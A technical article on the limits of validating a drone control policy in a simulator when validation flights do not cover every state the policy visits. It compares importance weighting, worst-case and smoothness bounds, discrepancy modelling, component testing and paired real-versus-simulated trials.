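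Weights can also help engineers decide which flights to make. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) note in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that when robotics researchers use importance sampling, the weighted data usually come from real tests, and the simulator only helps to choose which tests to run. Other methods, such as the one in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. For the drone, engineers could use the policy's simulated log to plan the next validation flights. Moving 50 of the 200 samples from band A to band D would cut band D's weight from 6 to 1 and raise the effective sample size for bands A to D from 63 to about 151.

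## Why does reweighting fail where there are no validation data?

Importance weighting multiplies measured errors by weights. In the drone example, the policy spends 10% of its time in band E, but nobody has measured the error there, so there is nothing to multiply. A simple construction proves that neither more flights of the same kind nor a better way of estimating the weights would help.

### Two drones with the same data

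Suppose there are two real drones and one simulator. The drones behave identically in bands A to D. In band E, the first drone does exactly what the simulator predicts, while the second stalls in a way that the simulator doesn't reproduce, so the simulator's one-step error for the second drone is 0.6. The validation flights never enter band E, so both drones have the same probability of producing any given set of 200 validation samples. The policy's log is also the same for both, because it comes from the simulator.

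Any estimation method computes a number from the validation samples, the simulator and the policy's log. These inputs are the same for both drones, so the estimate is too. But the policy's average error is 0.050 on the first drone and 0.050 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.110 on the second, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 0.030 for one of them. If the second drone's error in band E were 1, its average would be 0.150, and every method would be wrong by at least 0.050, half the uncovered share, for one of the drones. Statisticians would call the average error unidentified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it.

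The self-normalised estimate is 0.056 for both drones, and adding flights in bands A to D does not change it. More flights only shrink its standard error, from about 0.005 with 200 independent samples to 0.0005 with 20,000. If the real aircraft is the second drone, the true average is about 11 standard errors from the estimate with 200 samples and about 110 with 20,000. In a five-step episode scored from 0 to 1, the simulation lemma would limit the score gap to 0.28 if the average error were 0.056, but the true average gives a limit of 0.55.

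Both drones are consistent with the covariate shift assumption, which requires the error in a given state to be the same whoever is flying. Engineers can't use it to infer the error in a state where nobody has flown.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved similar results for machine learning in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner receives labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another, and has to predict the labels in the second. In validation, the measured errors correspond to the labels, and the policy's log supplies the unlabelled examples. They found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the learner's predictions in one and makes them much worse in the other.

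One of their examples places the labelled points at odd multiples of a small step and the unlabelled ones at even multiples. The true label is 0 at every odd point and 1 at every even one. Covariate shift holds, the two sets are as close together as you like, and each set has a simple rule that predicts it perfectly. Yet a learner that fits the odd points gets nearly all the even ones wrong. The equivalent for a drone would be a simulator that is accurate at 21, 23 and 25 metres per second and wrong at 20, 22 and 24. Engineers would reject that pattern because of what they know about airflow, but weighting doesn't use that knowledge.

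Ben-David and colleagues also point out that in a large domain, the two samples are unlikely to share any points, so the covariate shift assumption is consistent with any labels. If 200 validation samples and 2,000 policy visits fell at random over the earlier grid of about 9.8 million cells, we would expect 0.04 matching pairs. So even inside bands A to D, the weighted estimate relies on the simulator's error being similar at neighbouring points.

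Stronger assumptions do not necessarily make the problem easy. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) assumes that the two distributions are closely related and that some rule from a small class predicts the new labels perfectly. Even then, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the domain gets larger. In some settings most of those samples can be unlabelled, which would suit simulator validation because simulated visits take almost no effort to generate. But a simulated visit to band E shows only that the policy goes there. *Domain Adaptation: Can Quantity Compensate for Quality?* (2012) found that a learner restricted to a predefined class of rules can need data from the new distribution.

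### How the failure stays hidden

Self-normalising spreads band E's 10% over the other bands. The result, 0.056, is a good estimate of the average error during the 90% of the time that the policy spends in bands A to D, but reporting it as the average over all the policy's time would be misleading.

The usual checks on importance weights don't reveal the mistake, because they use only the weights of the validation samples. Suppose a second policy spends 60% of its time in band E and divides the rest among the other bands in the same proportions as before. Every sample's weight shrinks by the same factor, and most of the checks depend only on the relative sizes of the weights:

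| | 10% of time in band E | 60% of time in band E |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised estimate | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Effective sample size | 63 | 63 |
| Largest weight as a share of the total | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Mean weight | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Policy visits in bands without samples | 10% | 60% |
| True average if band E's error is 0.6 | 0.110 | 0.382 |

A bootstrap over flights doesn't help either, since resampling flights that never entered band E cannot produce one that did.

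The mean weight falls as the uncovered share grows. In the example it is exactly 0.9, because the shares of validation data are counted from the same 200 samples used to average the weights. If engineers instead knew the densities in advance and averaged the weights over 200 random samples, the standard error would be about 0.09, so a mean of 0.9 could easily be chance. They would need about 700 independent samples for a 10% gap to equal two standard errors. It is much easier to measure the uncovered share by counting the states the policy visits. With 2,000 independent simulated visits, the share in band E has a standard error below 0.007.

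Direct fitting forces the mean weight to equal 1, so the mean no longer serves as a warning. Ben-David and colleagues describe another method that removes this warning, proposed by Mansour and others in 2009. It chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sample as similar as possible to the new one. The closest possible match may still be poor, so engineers should check the remaining mismatch.

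The earlier closure check compared average band numbers, but comparing whole distributions is safer. Weighted shares of 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35 for bands A to D would match the policy's average of 3.1 but leave out band E, where the policy spends a tenth of its time. A method that fits its weights by matching averages could therefore pass a check on those averages without covering band E.

Smoothing the density estimate can make band E look covered. Suppose it spreads a tenth of band D's share into band E. Band E then appears to hold 0.005 of the validation data, and its weight appears to be 0.10 / 0.005 = 20, which is large but finite. A search of the policy's log for states with zero validation density will find none. The mean weight of the real samples also rises from 0.90 to 0.93, because band D now looks sparser than it is. But the weight of 20 is not applied to any measurement, because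 none of the samples is in band E.

Bell-shaped kernels create some overlap of this kind everywhere because they never reach zero. Classifiers can also create it by giving band E a probability slightly below 1. Counting raw samples in cells or within a fixed radius, before estimating any densities, is therefore a safer way to find gaps.

### Missing data and sparse data

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes importance sampling as having large variance in general, and as inapplicable where the original data, here the validation data, don't cover the new distribution. The paper calls such gaps typical of many high-dimensional problems.

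To see the difference, suppose pilots do occasionally stray into band E, so that each validation sample has a 0.1% chance of coming from there. The weight in band E is then 0.10 / 0.001 = 100. If the simulator's error there is 0.6, the plain weighted estimate from 200 samples behaves like this:

| Samples in band E | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | about 0.05 |
| 1 | 16% | about 0.35 |
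| 2 or more | 2% | 0.65 or higher |

These estimates average to the correct value of 0.110, but none of them is close to it. The effective sample size is also misleading, because it is higher when the important measurement is missing. It stays near 63 if band E has no samples and falls to about 7 if one sample lands there.

More flights of the same kind would eventually solve this problem, but it would take about 36,000 independent samples to bring band E's contribution to the standard error down to 0.01. If these flights can never reach the band, adding more won't help. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples would work just as well if every missing point had a very small probability instead of zero. A few hundred samples are often too few to tell the two cases apart.

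The samples alone can't show whether band E was impossible to reach or just rarely visited. If none of 200 independent samples falls in band E, the probability of a sample falling there could still be up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Engineers may know the answer from how people flew the aircraft. If the flight software limited the angle of attack to band D, more flights of the same kind won't reach band E, and they need a different kind. If pilots only tended to avoid high angles, further flights may reach band E, but flying there deliberately would take far fewer flights.

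### The coverage constant

The coverage constant C, which appeared in Ross and Bagnell's bound, is the largest value of the weight p(x) / q(x), where p is the policy's occupancy and q the distribution of the validation data. Reinforcement learning theorists also call it a concentrability coefficient, often taking the largest value over a whole class of policies. Since p(x) is never more than C × q(x), and errors are never negative:

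policy's average error ≤ C × average error over the validation data

For bands A to D, C is 6, which gives the earlier bound of 0.141 instead of the exact 0.050. The bound is higher because it has to allow for the possibility that all the simulator's error is in band D. If bands A to C had no error and band D had an error of 0.47, the validation average would still be 0.05 × 0.47 = 0.0235, and the policy's average would be 0.30 × 0.47 = 0.141. Engineers can't exclude this case from the validation average and C alone, but they can if they know the error in each band.

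With band E included, C is infinite and the bound is useless. C would still be infinite if the policy spent only a millionth of its time in band E, although that time could add at most 0.000001 to the average error. C can also be infinite when the data have no gap. If the airspeeds in the validation data and in the policy's log follow bell curves of equal width but different centres, the weight grows without limit in one tail, yet weighting can still work given enough samples. An infinite C therefore means only that this particular bound fails, and the uncovered share is a better guide to how much that matters.

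Dann and colleagues use the constant in a bound on the score of every policy in a chosen class at once. They write it as κ, and their tasks have no fixed length. Instead, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If the reward at each step is at most R, then:

largest score gap ≤ [γR / (1 − γ)] × κ × average one-step error over the data

Their occupancy sums a policy's visits instead of averaging them, so κ also grows with the length of the task. For bands A to D in the five-step drone episode, the same reasoning gives 5 × 6 × 0.0235 = 0.705, while the exact weights give 0.25.

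They call κ the critical bottleneck and write that "the guarantee is void" if the data don't cover the states that an adversarial policy would visit. Someone building a simulator before training has to cover the states that any policy produced by training might visit. An engineer with one finished policy needs only the constant for that policy, which may be much smaller.

### Why overlap is hard with many variables

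A finite constant becomes harder to achieve as the number of variables grows. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed this for studies that compare treated and untreated people in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Such studies need overlap, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of being in either group. Strict overlap requires everyone's chance of being treated to lie between η and 1 − η, where η is a fixed positive number. This is equivalent to putting upper and lower limits on the density ratio between the groups.

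Validation needs only the upper limit, because data from states the policy never visits do no harm. D'Amour and colleagues say that many of their results can be adapted to a one-sided condition. Suppose there are d uncorrelated variables, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the validation data, and no weight exceeds M. Adapting their argument gives:

average shift in a variable's mean ≤ √((M − 1) / d)

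If the largest weight is 10, the policy can shift a single variable by at most 3 standard deviations. With ten variables, the average shift can be at most 0.95 standard deviations, and with a hundred, at most 0.3. Each variable gives a little evidence about whether a state came from the policy or from the validation flights. With enough variables, even slight shifts make the source of most states almost certain, and the weights become extreme.

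A common remedy is trimming, or discarding the states without adequate overlap. D'Amour and colleagues proved that the share of states left after trimming is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. In the earlier example, where the policy shifts 20 variables by one standard deviation each, the best classifier is wrong about 1.3% of the time. Keeping every weight between 1/9 and 9 (an η of 0.1) would therefore leave at most 13% of an equal mixture of policy visits and validation samples. Like self-normalising, trimming also changes what is being estimated, because the result applies only to the states that remain.

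These limits are weaker when a few underlying factors explain most of the variation. A drone may log 50 channels that mostly reflect its speed, angle of attack and throttle, so its limit is closer to the one for three variables. Overlap is also easier to achieve if only a few variables differ between the policy's flights and the validation flights.

Using fewer variables would help too, but it can break the covariate-shift condition. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same conflict in medical and social research, where adding variables usually makes it more plausible that a comparison accounts for everything relevant, but makes overlap less plausible. For a drone, including payload, gusts and battery charge as variables makes it more plausible that the simulator's error depends only on those listed, but each addition is another way for the policy's flights to differ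 from the validation flights.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing variables that reveal which group a person belongs to but aren't needed for a fair comparison. Heading in still air, the earlier example of an irrelevant variable, is a good candidate for removal. Payload may also separate the states the policy visits from the validation data, but engineers can't drop it if the simulator models heavy loads badly.

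### Data for a policy nobody has trained yet

A simulator's builders need data that cover policies nobody has trained yet, which Dann and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem.

Their answer is to train a second policy to look for the simulator's errors. It acts in the real system, and its reward at each step is the simulator's one-step error there, measured by the Wasserstein distance. They proved that:

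largest score gap ≤ γ × L × largest total error that any policy can accumulate

L limits how quickly the expected future score in the simulator changes between states. The total error discounts later steps in the same way as the score does.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, although they call the result a duality and describe the two problems as formally equivalent. The policy that accumulates the most error may not be the one with the largest score gap. For example, the simulator could be wrong by several metres about how far a drone circling in a crosswind drifts sideways, but that error wouldn't affect a score that depends only on altitude. Seeking out errors is still a sensible way to choose data, but the theorem doesn't show that it finds the policy most able to exploit the simulator.

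The algorithm repeats four steps. First, the current data-collecting policy runs in the real system. Then a neural network called a critic learns to tell the real next states from the simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the simulator's error. Next, the simulator learns from the new data. Finally, the data-collecting policy learns to reach states where the estimated error is high. In the policy-training experiments, half of that policy's reward came from the ordinary task, so that it didn't waste time on situations such as a fallen robot tumbling.

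Dann and colleagues argue that the critic's mistakes correct themselves, because if it overestimates the error somewhere, the policy goes there and collects data that correct the estimate. This argument doesn't cover underestimates. If the critic underestimates the error in band E, nothing in the algorithm sends the drone there to collect the data that would correct it. One of their theorems bounds the score gap for the finished simulator, but it assumes that the data from every round already have a finite κ. Another proves that the process converges, but not that κ becomes finite.

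In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a square through a narrow gap in a wall, where wind pushed it downwards. The initial random data mostly missed the gap. The critic detected large errors at the wall and in the gap, and later rounds collected data there. The final simulator predicted the wind correctly.

The main accuracy test used five control tasks with between 3 and 23 state variables. The initial data under-represented what the researchers call high-sensitivity regions, such as foot contacts and joint limits. The table gives the root-mean-square error in predicting the next state:

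| Task | Sensitive regions, baseline | Sensitive regions, new method | All states, baseline | All states, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.134 |

In Dann and colleagues' experiments, prediction error in the sensitive regions fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. This factor does not measure the gap between simulated and real scores. The baseline learned only from the biased initial data, while the new method collected more, so the comparison shows that data from a neglected region improve a simulator there. It does not show how much of the gain came from the critic's choice of data. A baseline given the same number of extra samples, chosen at random, would have shown this. The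 method could also sample the "real" system, itself a simulated benchmark, at any state and action, which nobody can do with an aircraft in flight.

Weighting also caused trouble on the Hopper task. Raising the limit on importance weights from 3 to 10 increased the error in important regions from 0.077 to 0.119, and the error varied much more between runs.

Dann and colleagues' policy-training experiment, described near the start, was a fairer comparison because both methods collected their own data over a million steps in the stand-in for the real world. At 50 control steps a second, that would be about five and a half hours of flight, much of it spent deliberately looking for conditions that the simulator gets wrong. They acknowledge that their approach assumes such sampling is possible. They suggest that reweighting might help when the data are fixed, but they didn't test this, and reweighting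 couldn't supply any data for band E.

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, offer a partial solution. They use the simulator to train policies that explore, then run those policies on the real system to collect data. They reason that exploring usually takes less precision than completing a task. A robot arm needs an accurate sequence of movements to push a puck to a target, but almost any contact with the puck provides data on how it slides. A policy trained in simulation to push the puck failed in all six trials on a real arm when transferred directly, whereas learning from the exploratory policies' data succeeded in all six.

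The proof applies to a restricted class of systems and assumes that the simulator's one-step error stays below a fixed limit in every state, including states without data. The exploratory policies also have to run on real hardware, so the drone would have to fly in band E before anyone knows whether the simulator models its stall recovery correctly.

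## What can be claimed about states with no validation data?

Engineers who have never flown the drone in band E can still bound the policy's average error, but the bounds depend on what they assume about the simulator there. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range that is more likely to be wrong. They can also retrain the policy to avoid band E, or fly it there on the real drone and compare the results with the simulator's.

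### Worst-case bounds

The range given earlier for the policy's average error, 0.050 to 0.150, assumes only that the one-step error in band E lies between 0 and 1. Economists call limits of this kind Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who published them in 1990. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use them to predict, from records of an old decision rule, how well a new one would do when it sometimes takes actions the old one never took. They estimate the covered part of the average by importance weighting and bound the rest using the lowest and highest possible outcomes.

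Over a five-step episode, this range allows a score gap of up to 0.75. Counting episodes instead of steps can tighten that limit without any new assumption. The lemma's two coupled drones can diverge only once, so the chance that they diverge in band E is at most the chance that a simulated episode enters band E. The policy spends an average of half a step there per five-step episode. If the episodes that enter the band spend an average of 2.5 steps in it, only 20% of episodes enter. The limit on the score gap then falls from 0.75 to 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, and a policy that scores 0.9 in simulation is guaranteed a real score of at least 0.45 instead of 0.15. Counting episodes doesn't help if each visit to band E lasts a single step and occurs in a different episode.

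### Limits on how fast the error changes

A narrower range requires a limit on how much the error can differ between nearby states. If engineers assume that the error changes by at most 0.05 from one band to the next, band E's error must lie between 0.05 and 0.15, because band D's is 0.10. Band E then adds between 0.005 and 0.015 to the policy's average error, which lies between 0.055 and 0.065.

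Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If L is the largest change per unit of distance, then for an uncovered point x:

highest possible error at x = smallest value of [error at y + L × distance from x to y]

lowest possible error at x = largest value of [error at y − L × distance from x to y]

Here y runs over all the covered points. Khan and colleagues proved that uncovered points place no further limits on each other, so engineers can calculate the range directly from the distances. They also proved that nobody can get a narrower range from the same assumption, even with unlimited data of the same kind. They suggest trying several values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it:

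| Largest change per band | Possible error in band E | Policy's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.055–0.065 |
| 0.10 | 0–0.20 | 0.050–0.070 |
| 0.20 | 0–0.30 | 0.050–0.080 |
| 0.90 | 0–1 | 0.050–0.150 |

L can't be determined from the data. The measured errors rise by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 from band to band, so L must be at least 0.05. But the increases are getting larger, and if the next one is 0.07, band E's error is 0.17 and the policy's average error is 0.067, just outside the range in the first row. If the wing stalls in band E in a way the simulator misses, the increase could be 0.5 or more.

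A limit can also pass a check on smaller samples and then fail on larger ones. Khan and colleagues tested their method on samples drawn from a public data set of yeast records. With L = 2, the fitted outcomes obeyed the limit in at least 99.5% of runs with up to 5,000 samples, but in only 10.6% of runs with 10,000. Limits of 3 and above passed at every sample size. These checks used only the covered region, but the assumed limit matters mainly outside it.

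The range also has to be estimated, which takes many samples when there are many variables. With d variables and n samples, the mean squared error of the estimated endpoints falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)). At that rate, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many samples with one variable and 64 times as many with ten. Khan and colleagues do not yet have confidence intervals for the smoothness range, whereas standard ones exist for the worst-case range.

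Engineers can assume a direction of change, with or without a rate. If the error never falls as the angle of attack rises, band E's error is at least 0.10 and the policy's average is at least 0.060. This assumption seems easier to defend than a precise value of L, but it doesn't tighten the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety.

### Models of the simulator's discrepancy

Engineers often want a single estimate with an error bar instead of a range. Oberkampf and Roy's 2010 textbook on verification and validation describes one approach, which is to fit a trend to the measured disagreement and extend it. A straight line fitted to the errors in bands A to D predicts 0.12 for band E, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.02 to 0.22. A quadratic curve passes through all four points exactly and predicts 0.17. Neither the line nor the curve allows for a stall, and the line's prediction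 interval is valid only if the errors follow a straight line.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's method from 2001 is more flexible, and it has become the standard one in statistics. As Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, write it:

measurement(x) = η × simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

In this model, x is the condition, such as a speed and an angle, θ stands for unknown physical settings such as a drag coefficient, and η is a scaling factor. The discrepancy δ(x) is the simulator's remaining error. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends including this term when the differences between data and predictions still form a smooth pattern after fitting.

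Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Before seeing data, engineers usually give it a mean of zero, a standard deviation, and a length scale that sets how quickly the correlation between the values of δ at two points fades with distance. They then update the distribution with the data.

Suppose engineers choose a standard deviation of 5 newtons for the error in simulated lift. They make one precise measurement, in band D, and find that the real lift is 4 newtons above the simulated lift. With the correlation function Li and Xiong use, exp(−(distance / length scale)²), the model gives:

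| Distance from band D (bands) | Correction, length scale 1 | Standard deviation, length scale 1 | Correction, length scale 3 | Standard deviation, length scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

Far from the measurement, the standard deviation returns to the 5 newtons that the engineers chose before measuring anything, and it would return to 10 if they had chosen 10. The length scale, which they also chose, determines how far from the measurement this happens. With more measurements they could estimate both numbers from bands A to D, but using those estimates in band E assumes that the discrepancy varies there as it does in the other bands. The correction also shrinks to zero with distance, so the model predicts that the simulator is right wherever nobody has checked it.

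The unknown settings θ cause a second problem, which the lecture slides *Uncertainty quantification* illustrate with a simple machine. The real output is 0.65x / (1 + x/20), where x is the effort put in, and the simulator uses θx. The correct θ is 0.65, but the simulator leaves out a loss that grows with effort. If engineers ignore this discrepancy and fit θ to exact measurements spread evenly between 0 and 4, they get about 0.57, and more data in the same range would only make them more confident in that wrong value. At an effort of 6, they would predict 3.4, while the true output is 3.0.

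Adding the discrepancy δ makes the model fit but doesn't determine θ. A θ of 0.65 with a large δ fits the data as well as a θ of 0.57 with a small δ. Once δ has faded, the two versions predict different outputs, and both are too high. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied this example in detail. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), they found that the estimate of θ stays biased and that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

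Li and Xiong have made some progress on this by splitting the discrepancy into a part that remains when θ is correct and a part caused by a wrong θ. They separate the two by fixing the average of the first part over a chosen region, usually at zero. In an artificial example with a true θ of 2.5, the mean squared error of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method was 0.24 with 11 measurements and 0.29 with 61, so more data didn't help. The error of Li and Xiong's method was about 0.0001. Their method also predicted more accurately outside the range of the data than a method that picks the best-fitting θ.

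In that example, the average was zero, so the assumption was exactly right. In a later test, Li and Xiong deliberately fixed the average at wrong values, and the estimate of θ barely moved. They also report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chip-making, at temperatures far beyond the data. The method is promising where the simulator's equations are sound and the unknown is a physical constant, but if the simulator leaves out a stall, the method can't supply the missing equation.

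### Extrapolating from physical knowledge

Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, argue that physical theory justifies extrapolation by engineers. Most physics simulators combine reliable laws, such as conservation of momentum, with less reliable components, such as a formula for drag. Oliver and colleagues account for the simulator's error by correcting the less reliable component instead of the simulator's output. Correcting a drone's drag formula changes both its predicted position and its predicted airspeed, whereas correcting the predicted position directly doesn't show how wrong the predicted airspeed is.

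The demonstration uses a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper. Position measurements are available for weights with masses of 1 and 2, and the goal is to predict the top speed of a weight with a mass of 5. Newton's second law is reliable here. The damper model is unreliable because it assumes a constant damping coefficient, while the simulated coefficient changes as the damper warms up.

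Oliver and colleagues consider engineers with three levels of knowledge. The first group believe the constant coefficient is right and fit it to the data for the lighter weight. The predictions look close, but several measurements have a credibility of around one in a million or less under the fitted model, so the engineers have to reject the model. The second group know that the damper model is wrong but not why. They let the coefficient vary randomly, which makes the model consistent with the data for both weights. Oliver and colleagues say that these engineers still can't extrapolate, because they have no reason to expect the variation to be similar for a heavier weight.

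The third group use the same data and the same random coefficient, but they have noticed that the damper gets warm. They reason that a heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so it should heat the damper less and its damping should vary less. Separate fits for each weight agree with this, giving a standard deviation for the coefficient of 0.041 for the lighter weight and 0.023 for the heavier one. They therefore expect the variation fitted to the lighter weight to be more than enough for a mass of 5, and the true top speed falls well inside their predicted range.

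One observation about a warm damper justified the extrapolation, and no statistical method could have replaced that observation. But the check on it compared only two masses, and Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that many other phenomena could invalidate the argument in a real system. If the theory they treat as reliable is wrong, or omits something that doesn't affect the available measurements, their procedure may not detect the problem. For a drone in band E, the equivalent would be an aerodynamicist's explanation of how the flow separates from that particular wing, tested at the highest angles available.

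### Validating the parts separately

The same division into components can reduce how much engineers need to extrapolate. Oliver and colleagues require each unreliable component to stay within the range where it has been tested, but they allow the whole simulator to go beyond its tested range. In their example, a building's overall condition includes its shape and all the loads on it, but the formula for how its steel deforms depends only on local quantities such as strain and temperature. Engineers who have tested the steel over the right strains can therefore use the formula for a building that nobody has built.

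For a drone, using separate grids could greatly reduce the number of cells. The earlier grid, with ten variables of five classes each, had about 9.8 million. If the simulator consists of an aerodynamic model that depends on three of the variables, a motor model that depends on another three and a sensor model that depends on the remaining four, the separate grids have 125 + 125 + 625 = 875 cells. Engineers may also be able to test a component in conditions where they can't fly the drone. For example, a wind tunnel can hold a wing at the angles in band E without risking an aircraft.

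If the parts' outputs are random but independent of each other given the current state, both in reality and in the simulator, the simulator's one-step error is at most the sum of the parts' errors. Suppose tunnel tests show that the aerodynamic model's error in band E is at most 0.12, and bench tests show that the combined error of the motor and sensor models is at most 0.03. The simulator's error in band E is then at most 0.15, which lowers the upper limit on the policy's average error from 0.150 to 0.065.

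This works only if each part depends on the variables engineers think it depends on. Oliver and colleagues warn that a part may have a dependence that nobody has recognised and that doesn't appear in the simple tests. In the earlier example of the bending wing, payload changes the wing's shape in fast, gusty flight, so the aerodynamic model should include payload. Tests of a rigid wing in a wind tunnel would not reveal this. Tunnel tests may also not show the effect of motion, since a wing that pitches up quickly stalls differently from one held still.

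Engineers therefore still need some tests of the whole system, and the results have to depend on the part in question. Oliver and colleagues describe a pyramid, with many cheap tests of single components at the bottom and a few expensive tests of complete systems at the top. A hundred flights in cruise would test the complete system, but they would provide almost no evidence about the stall model because the simulator hardly uses it in cruise. A few flights near the top of band D, with a heavy payload in gusts, would better test whether the parts interact as the simulator assumes.

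Splitting the simulator into separately tested parts helps least with modelling opponents. No law comparable to conservation of momentum describes how an air-defence crew will react to a new policy, so there is no reliable framework for combining the parts.

### Keeping the policy in covered states

If engineers can't defend a claim about band E, they can train a policy to avoid that band. Two algorithms from 2020 established this approach for policies trained on recorded data. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step in proportion to the model's estimated error. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends the simulated episode with a low score when the policy reaches a point where several learned models disagree too much, which resembles the dead end that Kearns and Singh used for states with too little data.

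The simulation lemma explains why penalties can work. If the penalty at every point is at least the one-step error multiplied by the maximum score, the penalised simulated score is a lower limit on the real one. For the drone, engineers could use the measured errors as penalties in bands A to D and a penalty of 1 in band E. The original policy then scores 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. Suppose training with the penalty produces a policy that spends band E's 10% of its time in band C instead and scores 0.86 before penalties. Its average error is 0.055, so its penalised score is 0.86 − 5 × 0.055 = 0.585. The new policy scores 0.04 lower in simulation before penalties, but engineers can guarantee a real score of at least 0.585 instead of 0.15.

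The penalty is usually based on an ensemble's disagreement or a novelty score. Disagreement can greatly understate the error, as it did for Singh's walking robot, and a penalty that is too small gives no guarantee. Penalties based on a count of validation samples avoid this problem but can rule out states where the simulator is accurate. More recently, Hemo and colleagues combined real and simulated data with Conservative Q-Learning (2020), which lowers the estimated scores of actions missing from the data.

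A policy that never enters band E in simulation may still enter it in reality. The real drone can get there only after its trajectory diverges from the simulated one, so in the example above the probability is at most 5 × 0.055, or about 28% per episode. The true probability is probably far lower, but it isn't zero, because a gust could push the drone into a stall that the simulator wouldn't produce from the same state.

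Engineers could instead leave the policy alone and restrict what they claim, for example by accrediting the simulator only for angles up to band D. The drone then needs something to enforce that limit in flight, such as software that overrides the policy near the edge of band D. Engineers have to simulate and validate the policy together with this override, because the override changes which states the drone visits. The override also has to act before the drone reaches band E, or it will be recovering at angles with no validation data.

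A restricted claim is easy to misread. "The policy scores 0.93 in episodes that stay within bands A to D" may be true, but it leaves out the 20% of simulated episodes that go outside those bands, where the drone may most need to perform well. Hard manoeuvres at high angles may be part of the reason for using a learned policy in a military drone.

### Flying the policy and correcting the simulator

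The remaining option is to run the policy on the real system. Real trials collect data from the states the policy visits, including band E, so engineers don't need to reweight older data or assume anything about unvisited states. The drawback is the number of trials required, which simulation can sometimes reduce.

Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by pairing each real trial with a simulated one under the same starting conditions. They then run many more simulations and calculate:

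corrected score = average simulated score over all runs + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose the drone policy averages 0.90 over 1,000 simulated runs, and in 30 paired trials it averages 0.91 in simulation and 0.76 in reality. The corrected score is 0.90 − (0.91 − 0.76) = 0.75. This is slightly below the real flights' average of 0.76 because, judging by their simulated scores, those 30 flights had slightly easier conditions than usual. Even a badly biased simulator doesn't bias this estimate, because the pairs measure the simulator's bias over whole episodes.

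The correction helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. When both kinds of score are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects, using 60 paired trials each time:

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Result of adding simulations |
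|---|---|---|
| Trained only on picking up a tomato, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% fewer real trials needed |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% fewer real trials needed |
| General-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | no saving |

In the first test, the confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Running more than a few hundred extra simulations made little further difference, because the uncertainty about the 60 differences remained. In the third test, the policy did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble.

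These guarantees require the extra simulations to represent the same range of conditions as the real trials. The team had only about 120 real objects, so most of the simulated objects came from a separate library, which they filtered to remove types with no real counterpart. If the library's objects were easier to grasp, the corrected score would be too high, and comparing the pairs wouldn't reveal the error. For a drone, engineers would have to draw the wind, payload and targets for real and simulated runs from the same list.

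A related technique, control variates, multiplies the simulated scores by an adjustable factor before the correction. Hemo and colleagues give the standard result that, with the best factor and a precisely known simulated average, the variance falls to 1 − (correlation)² of its original value. A correlation of 0.72 would leave 48% of the variance, and one of −0.05 would leave almost all of it. With the best factor, a useless simulator doesn't make the estimate worse, as it can with the simple correction. But engineers have to estimate the factor from the same few trials. When Badithela and colleagues tried control variates in a test between two simulators, the intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulations.

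In April 2026, Mahboob and colleagues proposed a different method that needs no pairs. Before each real trial, it bets on whether the result will be above or below the running estimate. The bet is larger when a bank of simulators predicts an average far from that estimate, and smaller when the simulators predict widely scattered results. After each trial, the method gives more influence to the simulators that best predicted the result. The final estimate is the average of the real results, weighted by bet size.

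One test of the method used a robot arm that moved a small bucket to a target 102 mm away. The test treated the average placement error over 119 trials as the truth, then estimated it from sets of 30 consecutive trials. Most versions of the method came closer to the truth than a plain average did, particularly in the later trials. The simulators were made-up probability distributions, with no model of the arm. A bank of 17 distributions, deliberately skewed towards low values, didn't help.

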